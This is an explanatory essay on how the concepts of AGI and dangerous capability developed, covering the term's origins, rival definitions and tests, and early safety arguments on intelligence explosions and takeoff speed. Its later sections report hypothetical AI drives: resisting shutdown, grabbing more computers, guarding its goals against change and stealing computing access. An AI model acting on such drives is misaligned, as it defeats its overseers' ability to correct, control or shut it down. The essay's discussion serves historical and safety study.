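# How the Concepts of AGI and Dangerous Capability Have Changed Since the Early 2010s

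## Where the term AGI came from and who used it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI system that can handle a wide range of problems, including ones its designers never prepared it for. Researchers have always disagreed about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform. In the early 2010s, few people outside some small circles used the term. Within those circles, it meant a machine that could think about any subject as people do, and most members who wrote about safety expected such a machine to be dangerous soon after it appeared. The phrase "dangerous capability" has since come to mean, more specifically, an ability of an AI system that could cause severe harm if somebody misused it or if the system pursued the wrong aims. People revised both ideas as engineers built systems that did not fit the early picture well.

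"General" marks a contrast with narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The stock example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that Deep Blue could not even play checkers. They had no machine to cite as an example of generality, so they used humans. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, and neither can do the other's work, but a human who watches them can learn to do both. A general AI could likewise learn chess, then checkers, then driving, without engineers starting over each time.

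### A name for a disreputable subject

In the preface to *Artificial General Intelligence 2008* (2008), the proceedings of the first AGI conference, editors Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin recalled that AI researchers had first aimed to build "thinking machines", found the task harder than expected, and gradually moved to programs for particular jobs. In the same volume, Joscha Bach, who designs software models of whole minds, wrote that the original project was "widely regarded as a failure" and that most AI researchers had themselves given it up. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that the "vast bulk" of the field now worked on tasks such as chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving, and they granted that some of the resulting programs were extremely successful.

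So the old ambition became disreputable. Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked on it since the late 1980s, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), that in the 1990s people "thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. In excerpts from *DeepMind: The Podcast* (2022), Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said the idea was "lunatic fringe" around 2010 to 2012 and described people in the field rolling their eyes and walking away. Both men were speaking after their side had done very well, and they may exaggerate the early scorn. Some people at established institutions were also willing to be involved. When Mary-Anne Williams (2007) circulated the *CFP*, the call for papers for that first conference, the programme committee included people from IBM Research, Intel, Los Alamos National Laboratory and a Max Planck Institute.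 But according to a history on Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* page, phrases like "human-level AI" only became "less taboo" in the 2000s and were still far from popular. Anyone who wanted to work on the subject therefore had a practical reason to want a new term for it.

The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) was mainly about the risk of war from molecular manufacturing, in which factories of microscopic machines copy themselves and a country could multiply its arsenal in days or even hours. A rival that started one generation of copying late would face roughly twice its own force, and the pressure to strike first would be enormous. Gubrud saw artificial general intelligence as a second source of the same danger. He meant machines that could replace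 human brains in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle, whether or not they were conscious. A military run by such machines would lose the restraint that comes from relying on human soldiers and engineers, who get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless wars.

The term AGI was therefore associated with danger from the beginning, though Gubrud worried mostly about what governments would do with obedient machines. He knew the argument that machines would escape human control, but he was more frightened by a technology "committed to warfare and divided against itself." He also guessed, fairly accurately in hindsight, that real AI systems would be "only roughly anthropomorphic" and would bypass human equivalence by unexpected routes.

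The phrase did not spread from there. Its second origin is a book title, as Goertzel (2011) recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. In about 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on powerful, broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the other options less. He objected to one of them, Ray Kurzweil's "strong AI", because it implied that all other AI was weak, which seemed the wrong word for Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for John Searle's separate question of whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also liked that AGI echoed the "g factor", the quantity that psychologists suppose IQ tests measure.

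*Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002), a chapter that Peter Voss put online that August, supports the rough date. It already used "AGI", though it still gave the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Later sources disagree about who coined the term. DeepMind's introduction to its podcast episode *The road to AGI* credits Legg, while Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says Gubrud introduced it in 1997. Going by the documents, Gubrud used the term first. Legg seems to have come up with it independently, and Goertzel brought it into wider use.

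Springer lists the hardcover of Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* as published on 30 November 2006, with a copyright date of 2007, which is the year people cite. Goertzel remembered the date as 2005. In the preface, he and Pennachin wrote that this body of work had never had a name and that they were giving it one. A small workshop had already met in Bethesda, Maryland, in May 2006, and the first full conference, AGI-08, followed in Memphis in March 2008. When Goertzel announced the conference in April 2007, he hoped that it would help to crystallise AGI as "a coherent and critical field of research". Its organisers accepted 49 papers.

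### Who used the word, and for what

The researchers around those conferences used AGI as a shared name for their goal of building a whole mind. They otherwise had little in common. The call for papers was open to logicians, neural-network builders, roboticists, mathematicians and anyone with an approach "that the conference organizers have never heard of". They could share the term without defining it precisely. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field's foundations, roughly described intelligence as a general-purpose capability and treated the precise definition as one of the questions for the field to work out.

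The Singularity Institute wanted the word for a different purpose. Yudkowsky helped found the institute in 2000, and in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its old name refers to the "technological singularity", the idea that once machines can improve themselves, progress will accelerate beyond what people can foresee. In 2009 Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI where many of the institute's readers gathered. The institute and its readers needed a name for the technology whose safety worried them, and the chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky explains most clearly why "AI" alone was not enough.

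Their argument starts from the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since a program whose every move they could predict would have played no better than they did. They could still be confident that the moves would tend towards a win, because the rules of chess define winning. An AGI would act in thousands of settings, including some that no human had encountered, and nobody can specify in advance what a good action would be in those. Engineers could not test its behaviour in every setting, so they would have to verify what the system was trying to do. On this view, generality changes the kind of safety problem, and a person may worry about AGI without worrying about chess computers.

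In this chapter, the two authors called AGI "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI", a phrase that echoes the title Goertzel had dropped as too provocative. The remark also helps date the word's rise, since a draft was in circulation by 2011. LessWrong readers discussed the draft that year in *LINK* (2011), where one was surprised that it never used "friendly", Yudkowsky's own word for a safe AI. The two had evidently chosen their vocabulary, including AGI, for outsiders.

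The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed, was more interested in AI that surpassed humans than in AI that matched them. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) described the centre as studying the largest technological trends and challenges on a timescale of centuries, and for that purpose a machine only as capable as a person was an intermediate stage. Bostrom used the word superintelligence for an AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field of thought. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) expected superintelligence to be the most important invention ever made, because it would then make further inventions itself.

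AGI and superintelligence are different concepts, though people now often conflate them. Generality refers to the range of problems a system can take on, while superintelligence also depends on how well it solves them. Musser illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the earliest large language models, which were general but "barely articulate". Most early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because they saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

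Demis Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the open goal of building AGI, at a time when saying so could end a conversation. According to TIME, Legg tested job applicants by talking to them about how soon AGI might come and what risks it might carry, to see how they reacted. He took the title of chief AGI scientist after the company merged with Google Brain in 2023.

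These groups had ties to one another. Legg had worked for Goertzel. Yudkowsky spoke at the Bethesda workshop, and Goertzel and Pennachin included a chapter by him in their book, alongside chapters by the theorist Marcus Hutter and by builders such as Voss. The 2008 proceedings included Stephen Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would develop, which safety writers cited for years. In 2012 the AGI conference met in Oxford, with Bostrom among the speakers and a companion meeting on the risks. The groups shared a term but still disagreed. In 2015 Goertzel's *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* spent more than thirty pages on Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Goertzel read Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of AI development, perhaps even its restriction to a few government-approved researchers, which could have affected his own years-long effort to build AGI.

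The jasmi.news newsletter essay *agi (disambiguation)* traces the way people now talk about AI to "50 people in a hyper-niche subculture". That number is too low, judging by the conference lists alone, but the essay is roughly right about where the vocabulary came from.

### What AI could do around 2011

AGI looked remote in the early 2010s. In February 2011 IBM's Watson, a machine for answering quiz questions, beat two champions of the television show *Jeopardy!*. Programs could recognise speech and sort photographs, but they made errors that users noticed. According to Scientific American, no vision system exceeded estimated human performance at classifying objects until 2015. Bostrom and Yudkowsky could write, without expecting disagreement, that every algorithm at or above human level was competent only in a single restricted domain.

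The AGI projects were modest. One team at the 2008 conference presented Eddie, a character in the online world Second Life who could reason about his own beliefs roughly as well as a four-year-old. Hugo de Garis had a grant of three million yuan to build what he called China's first artificial brain. It would use about 15,000 small neural networks to steer a robot, and would run on equipment costing about $3,000. Other papers proposed architectures, logics and plans.

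One abstract in that volume proposed that a machine could best acquire the knowledge it needed by learning from the text, images and video already online, which is close to what later worked. The abstract recommended using a Bayesian probability model, which would form explicit hypotheses about objects and events.

### Language models and agents

A large language model is a neural network (in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers) that developers train on text. During training, the network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual next word would have received a higher probability. It repeats this over more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. To write, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the passage and repeats.

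Predicting how a text continues is formally a narrow task, but a model needs more than grammar to do it for a passage about chemistry or a quarrel. Musser reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that the task is special because it forces the model to learn a good deal about the world. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions. After that, the same system can translate a letter, explain a proof or write a program, so nobody has to build a separate one for each task.

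A model by itself only produces text. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line. The model writes out an action, the software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses what to do next. This repeats until the job is finished or somebody stops it. AGI theorists had long used "agent" more loosely, for anything that acts to reach goals. They mostly pictured broad ability and independent action arriving together in one machine, but engineers achieved broad ability first.

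Seven systems mark the distance from 2012 to the present:

- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and turned much of the field towards neural networks.
- 2016: AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.
- 2020: GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, could attempt many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions.
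- 2023: GPT-4, its successor, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, the test for American lawyers.
- 2024: o3, which OpenAI announced that December, worked through long chains of reasoning before it answered.
- 2025: GPT-5 came out in August, by the date that Fortune (2026) gives.
- 2026: GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September, and with it OpenAI's suggestion that AGI might have arrived or be close.

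## Early definitions of general intelligence and what they would count

Whether a system like GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition, and by 2014 researchers had at least half a dozen to choose from. But Pat Hayes, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, would not predict when human-level AI would arrive because he did not accept the idea "as meaningful", and two other AI scientists gave similar answers. In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, quoted all three and argued that an imprecise working definition could still be useful.

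Goertzel and Pennachin had already given an imprecise definition of AGI along with the name. They described a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve new problems that it did not know about when it was created. They did not specify how much self-understanding is reasonable or how many contexts make a variety, but their definition does exclude Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

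### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a definition of intelligence exact enough to write as an equation. They started from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looked for what these had in common. Most described someone who succeeds at something while dealing with surroundings they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter reduced this to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

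To turn the sentence into mathematics, they treated every task as a repeated exchange of signals. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to learn them from the rewards.

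An agent's universal intelligence is then

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where

- $\pi$ is the agent, which can be a program or a person pressing keys;
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total reward;
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment;
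- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it;
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum, which halves with every extra bit of complexity;
- $\Upsilon$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

Legg and Hutter weighted the environments because $E$ is infinite, and nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. If preferring simple patterns is part of intelligence, a test of intelligence should on average reward agents that do so.

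*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The choice of weights greatly affects an agent's score. A real kitchen would take an extremely long program to simulate, so skill in kitchens adds almost nothing to the score, however much people may care about it.

A made-up case with only two environments shows how the weighting works. Environment X has complexity 2 and environment Y has complexity 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, so its score is 0.9/4 + 0.1/32, or about 0.228. Agent B's expected reward is 0.5 in X and 1 in Y, so its score is about 0.156.

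| | Reward in X | Reward in Y | Score if X has complexity 2 and Y has 5 | Score if X has complexity 5 and Y has 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.053 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.266 |

The last column swaps the two complexities, and B now scores five times as much as A, although neither agent has changed. The swap is possible because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. The difference is limited because one machine can always run a translator for the other's programs, which adds only a fixed number of bits, but three bits were enough to reverse the order here. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the machine can change the ranking and that nobody had found an elegant solution. They expected the effect to be minor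 for highly intelligent agents, provided that both reference machines were simple.

A worse obstacle to using the measure is that $K$ cannot be computed. To prove that a program is the shortest that produces a given output, someone would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those programs will still be running, and no general method can tell which of them will ever stop. A search can therefore keep finding shorter programs without establishing that it has found the shortest. Legg and Veness called the measure "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and acknowledged that a practical test would not be straightforward to build.

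Legg and Hutter had expected this complaint. They compared intelligence with randomness, which mathematicians also define in a way that no finite test can confirm. If mathematicians instead defined a random sequence as one that passes a certain list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought it was better to define the ideal cleanly and then improve the tests.

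Legg and Hutter could still compare some agents without calculating their scores. Deep Blue would score very low because it does well only at chess, which is one complicated environment among infinitely many. A trivial program that records how much reward each action has brought, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, would score highest, but no computer could run it. They did not know how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, so they thought a person might not score very highly compared with some learning algorithms. They set no minimum score for general intelligence.

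### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky's definition was close to this one but also took account of the resources an agent uses. By "optimization" he meant steering the world towards outcomes that the agent prefers. He measured it by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own standards, as the one it achieved. Each halving of that fraction adds one bit of optimization power, so if only one outcome in 1,024 is that good, the agent has produced ten bits.

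In a post of October 2008, summarised in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, Yudkowsky said that intelligence should be measured as optimization power divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into making the system. "Cross-domain" adds that the agent must optimize efficiently in many different fields.

In *Economic Definition of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a definition of intelligence should account for the resources used. Natural selection has produced impressive designs, but it took 3.85 billion years. Human engineers with that much time and as many experiments would do far better, so a definition should not make the two look equally intelligent. He also wanted a definition that was not "parochial to humans", and compared giving machines an IQ test to the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q test" standardised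 on the average pigeon. Finally, he wanted creative shortcuts to count, noting that in real life a chess player can pick the opponent's queen off the board or shoot the opponent. Counting such moves would be odd in a measure of chess skill, but it makes sense for someone worried about what a machine might do to reach its goals.

A commenter called Toby thought the measure was too vague to criticise properly and offered two example problems. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two sequences qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the bits must form a pleasant song when played as a music file. Many more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, although writing a good song is plainly harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first problem looks easy only because a person sees the short program that solves it. Somebody trying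 sequences at random would find it harder than the song. This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it means his bits do not measure what people usually call difficulty.

He also admitted that dividing by "total resources" was "handwaving", a way of saying that resources matter, and that he could not measure optimization power on any real problem. He might have to settle for a partial ranking, in which one mind counts as more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources.

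In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) adopted the definition of intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimization of the world according to its preferences. They reasoned that if two agents achieve the same things but one needs far more computing time, the one that needs less seems to be acting more intelligently.

Legg and Hutter had already rejected including resource limits in a definition of intelligence, calling them "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller. Under Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, the rat would be more intelligent. An AI system that needs a building full of computers to match one office worker might be as intelligent as the worker by Legg and Hutter's definition, but much less intelligent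 by Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

### Tests that somebody could run

These definitions would not help anyone tell whether a particular machine was AGI. In MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), Muehlhauser kept efficient cross-domain optimization as the underlying idea, added the ability to transfer learning from one field to another, and then looked for tests of AGI.

Muehlhauser first described a system that should fail these tests, a hypothetical "Kludge AI" made by combining all the best narrow programs. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. Individual people are uneven in the same way, he noted, so unevenness alone could not disqualify it. The problem was that the Kludge AI had no guaranteed ability to cope with a fairly arbitrary new problem, or to use in one field what it had learned in another. Legg and Hutter had similarly observed that a machine with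 separate routines for number series, analogies and shapes might earn a respectable score on an IQ test and be useless at anything else.

Muehlhauser listed four tests in what he thought was increasing order of difficulty. The easiest was the $100,000 Loebner Prize version of the Turing test, in which a program would have to convince half the judges that it was human during a 30-minute conversation using sound and images as well as text. The result of such a test depends heavily on the judges. Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed a Turing test because, as one judge explained, no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

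The coffee test, which came next, requires a robot to go into an ordinary American house it has never seen and work out how to make coffee, including finding the machine and the coffee and understanding the buttons. The idea goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2007 that nobody would ever build such a robot. The person who turned this remark into a test describes it in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. In his version, the robot starts outside the front door and has to ring or knock. Foresight's companion post, *AI: how close are we?*, expressed doubt that any existing robot could come close to passing.

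Goertzel's robot college student test was supposed to be even harder than the coffee test. A robot would enrol at a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans", and earn its degree. That ranking now looks doubtful, since GPT-4 did well on a simulated bar exam but could not handle physical objects.

The employment test was the hardest to pass. Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, proposed it in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. He first required that AI programs "be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He then relaxed this to require only that machines have the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not any employer uses the machines. His lecture slides give examples of jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

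Muehlhauser leaned towards this last test. He suggested giving the machine a vocational exam for each job on a standard list, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial driver's licence. He conceded this was a bit unfair, since he doubted any one person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime of training for each, and an AGI ought to train itself much faster.

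The employment test also does not require one general machine. Engineers could in principle pass it by writing a separate program for every job. Nilsson himself argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. But his test measures whether machines can do the work, and a sufficiently large Kludge AI might do it.

Muehlhauser expected to replace his working definition within about 20 years, which is relevant to the later dispute over moved goalposts. Leading AI scientists had once thought that a successful chess machine would reach the core of human intellect, and he admitted that in the 1960s he might have taken a self-driving car for a sign of AGI.

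### Where the definitions differ

People who argued about these definitions were often arguing about different things, and it helps to separate six of them.

The early definitions differ in breadth, or the range of problems that count. Legg and Hutter's includes every computable environment, while the coffee test includes only one chore, making coffee in any house. Although the task is narrow, the test's supporters relied on the variety of houses to make it a test of general ability.

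Level is how well the system has to perform. Earning a degree is a definite standard, and so, roughly, is doing a job well enough to replace the person. Legg and Hutter's definition and Yudkowsky's each give a scale with no pass mark. A researcher can use such a scale to compare two programs, but not to decide whether either is an AGI.

Some of the definitions require learning and others only ability. Goertzel and Pennachin explicitly included learning, and a universal intelligence score depends on it because the agent starts with no knowledge of each environment. A machine that already had every skill would pass the employment test without learning anything. The AI researcher François Chollet later centred his criticism of skill-based definitions on this distinction between learning and skill.

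Autonomy is how much a system does without a person supplying the next step. Goertzel and Pennachin called for "self-control", and Nilsson called for complete automation. The definitions also differ on whose goals the system pursues. In the Legg-Hutter framework, rewards come from the environment, while Yudkowsky judged an agent by its own preferences.

Making coffee and cleaning a hotel room both require embodiment, which means having a body that can act in the physical world. Legg and Hutter deliberately allowed any channel that can carry signals, so a program that only reads and writes text is eligible under their definition.

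Efficiency is how much an agent achieves for the resources it uses. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Salamon included it in their definitions of intelligence. Goertzel seems to have moved towards including it too. Legg and Hutter quote him in 2006 on "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and by 2013 the version Muehlhauser quoted ended with "using limited computational resources".

### Four cases

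The table below applies each definition, as literally as possible, to a pocket calculator, an average adult, GPT-4 as OpenAI released it in 2023, and a frontier agent of late 2026. The agent can work by itself for long stretches but has no body. "Undecided" means the definition's wording does not settle the case.

| Definition | Calculator | Average adult | GPT-4 (2023) | Frontier agent (late 2026) |
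|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel and Pennachin's description | No: one kind of problem, no learning | Yes | Undecided: many kinds of problem, but little self-control | Undecided: acts by itself, but how much self-understanding is "reasonable"? |
| Universal intelligence | Very low score | Undecided: score unknown | Undecided: score unknown, no pass mark | Undecided: score unknown, no pass mark |
| Efficient cross-domain optimization | No: one domain | Yes | Undecided: no agreed way to count resources | Undecided: no agreed way to count resources |
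| Turing test, Loebner Prize version | No | Yes, with sensible judges | No: took in text and images, but not live sound | Undecided: final rules not fixed |
| Coffee test | No | Yes | No: no body | No, unless it controls a robot; then undecided |
| Robot college student test | No | Undecided: many adults have no degree | No: could not attend a course by itself | Undecided: would an online degree count? |
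| Employment test | No | No, if one person must do every job | No | No for cleaning; undecided for desk jobs |

The calculator is the only easy case, since no definition in the table mistakes its skill at arithmetic for generality.

An adult human does worse on these tests than one might expect, given that humans were the only known example of general intelligence. Nearly everyone would fail Muehlhauser's list of vocational exams. A single person would pass Nilsson's employment test only if being able to learn any one of the jobs were enough, and his wording does not support that reading.

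The early definitions that clearly exclude GPT-4 usually do so because it lacked a body or could not work on its own for long, not because it lacked breadth, the quality early writers most wanted to capture. The agent of 2026 has overcome much of the second limitation but still has no body. If it were connected to a robot, it could take the coffee test, but someone would still have to test whether it could find the coffee in an unfamiliar house.

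## How early safety writers expected AGI to arrive

Safety writers in the early 2010s expected a small group to work out how to build a machine with general intelligence. The machine would then redesign itself, and within weeks or even hours it would be far more capable than its makers and pursuing whatever goal they had given it.

The case below combines arguments that I. J. Good, Stephen Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Salamon and Bostrom made between 1965 and 2014. No single author set it out in exactly this form.

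1. General intelligence is close to a single quantity, which a machine can have more or less of.
2. A machine with a lot of it will act as an agent, choosing its actions to reach goals.
3. Such a machine can improve its own design.
4. The human level is therefore only a brief stop on the way up.
5. So AGI becomes dangerous soon after it appears.

A highly intelligent machine without goals might do nothing until someone asked it a question. If AI surpassed human ability slowly, people would have years to study a machine about as intelligent as themselves and decide what to do about it.

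### The intelligence explosion

The oldest part of the case comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), written by a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

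Discussions of AI rarely omit Good's passage, as Gizmodo points out, but they sometimes omit its ending. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) stops quoting just before the condition about docility, which is odd given how much of his work was about that condition. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, summarises Good as expecting machines to keep improving themselves, "quickly leaving human intelligence far behind". The word "quickly" is their addition, since Good's passage gives no timetable beyond whatever "explosion" implies.

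Good's deduction also starts from a machine that already outclasses everybody, so it does not show that a machine of ordinary human ability would soon become superhuman. He addressed that step separately. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that building a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He gave no calculation for this figure, which rests on the assumption that engineers can get more intelligence by paying for more machinery.

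In a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) used a scale of intelligence to illustrate the same assumption. He complained that people put the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other, when the two would be almost the same point on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. An AI might pass mice and chimpanzees while everyone still called it stupid, because it could not speak fluently or write scientific papers. It might then go from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. Yudkowsky expected real progress to be less steady than this, because he thought self-improvement would speed it up.

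In 2013 Yudkowsky described intelligence as "that sort of smartish stuff coming out of brains" and considered this good enough for his purpose, without insisting on an exact measure. If a machine could build a Dyson sphere, a shell of equipment around a star, he thought it would hardly matter whether anyone called the machine intelligent. That is a fair way to argue about powerful machines, but it leaves open whether all the abilities that make up intelligence would arrive together.

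### Why a machine would have goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a machine with a harmless goal could be dangerous. Suppose engineers build a robot only to win at chess. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot win while it is off. It would also have a reason to acquire more computers, which would let it search more moves, and to protect its goal, because it would win fewer games if its makers gave it a different one.

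Omohundro expected these tendencies, along with a tendency to self-improve, in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He called them drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", though a few exceptional systems would want to change their own goals. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a critical blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems, took him to be describing existing AIs. That reading overlooks the words "sufficiently advanced", which exclude systems like a 2007 chess program that had no model of being switched off. But Omohundro's argument does depend on the machine seeking goals.

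Yudkowsky described how to build an agent that pursues paperclips. A program would correctly work out how many paperclips would result from any action, and a second component would carry out whichever action produced the most. He used this example to support what he and Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a very capable mind could have almost any goal. The example shows that dangerous agents are possible, but not that a capable machine has to be one, because the program only answers questions until somebody connects it to a component that acts.

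Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, focused on this gap when he reviewed the Singularity Institute's work on LessWrong in 2012. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can, then displays the route and stops. He suggested that an AGI might work the same way, calculating which action best served some aim, explaining the calculation, and leaving the decision to its user. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, as opposed to an agent, and thought the institute had neglected the difference.

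Yudkowsky replied that a driver can check a route at a glance, but nobody could check a plan that affected the whole world. The user would not know which consequences to ask about, and a tool that searched for plans without understanding what people cared about could recommend a disastrous one. In 2016 the essayist Gwern Branwen also objected that customers would prefer agents, because an AI that acts by itself saves them the trouble of reading and approving every step. Companies would therefore turn their tools into agents even if the tools were safer.

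### How fast it would happen

Yudkowsky expected the intelligence explosion to start with a "seed AI", the first AI that improves its own design without human help. It would not need to be very intelligent at first. He expected a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, rather than a slow takeoff, which would take years.

Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, wrote the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

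$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power here means the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance means how hard the next improvement is to find. While people do the work, effort grows only as fast as they can hire and fund researchers. Once the system does most of the work, each improvement also makes it better at improving itself. Progress then speeds up unless the remaining improvements get harder just as quickly. Bostrom leaned towards a fast takeoff without ruling out a slow one.

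Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, to explain the same problem. A chain reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average, and dies out if it leads to fewer than one. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly because the reaction depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that emerged late, without which the average would have been below 1. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring the average to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken less than a second and a half.

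Yudkowsky asked what happens when an AI uses the results of its thinking to improve how it thinks, and he described three possible answers.

- In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain needs exponentially more work than the one before, so the return on work grows only as its logarithm. With logarithms to base 10, a million units of thinking bring a gain of 6 units. Putting those 6 back in raises the gain to about 6.000003, and further rounds add almost nothing.
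- In an "intelligence combustion", AIs join an economy that is already growing and gradually speed it up, but no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", the first machine to get a sustained return improves itself at once, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers. It does not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory.

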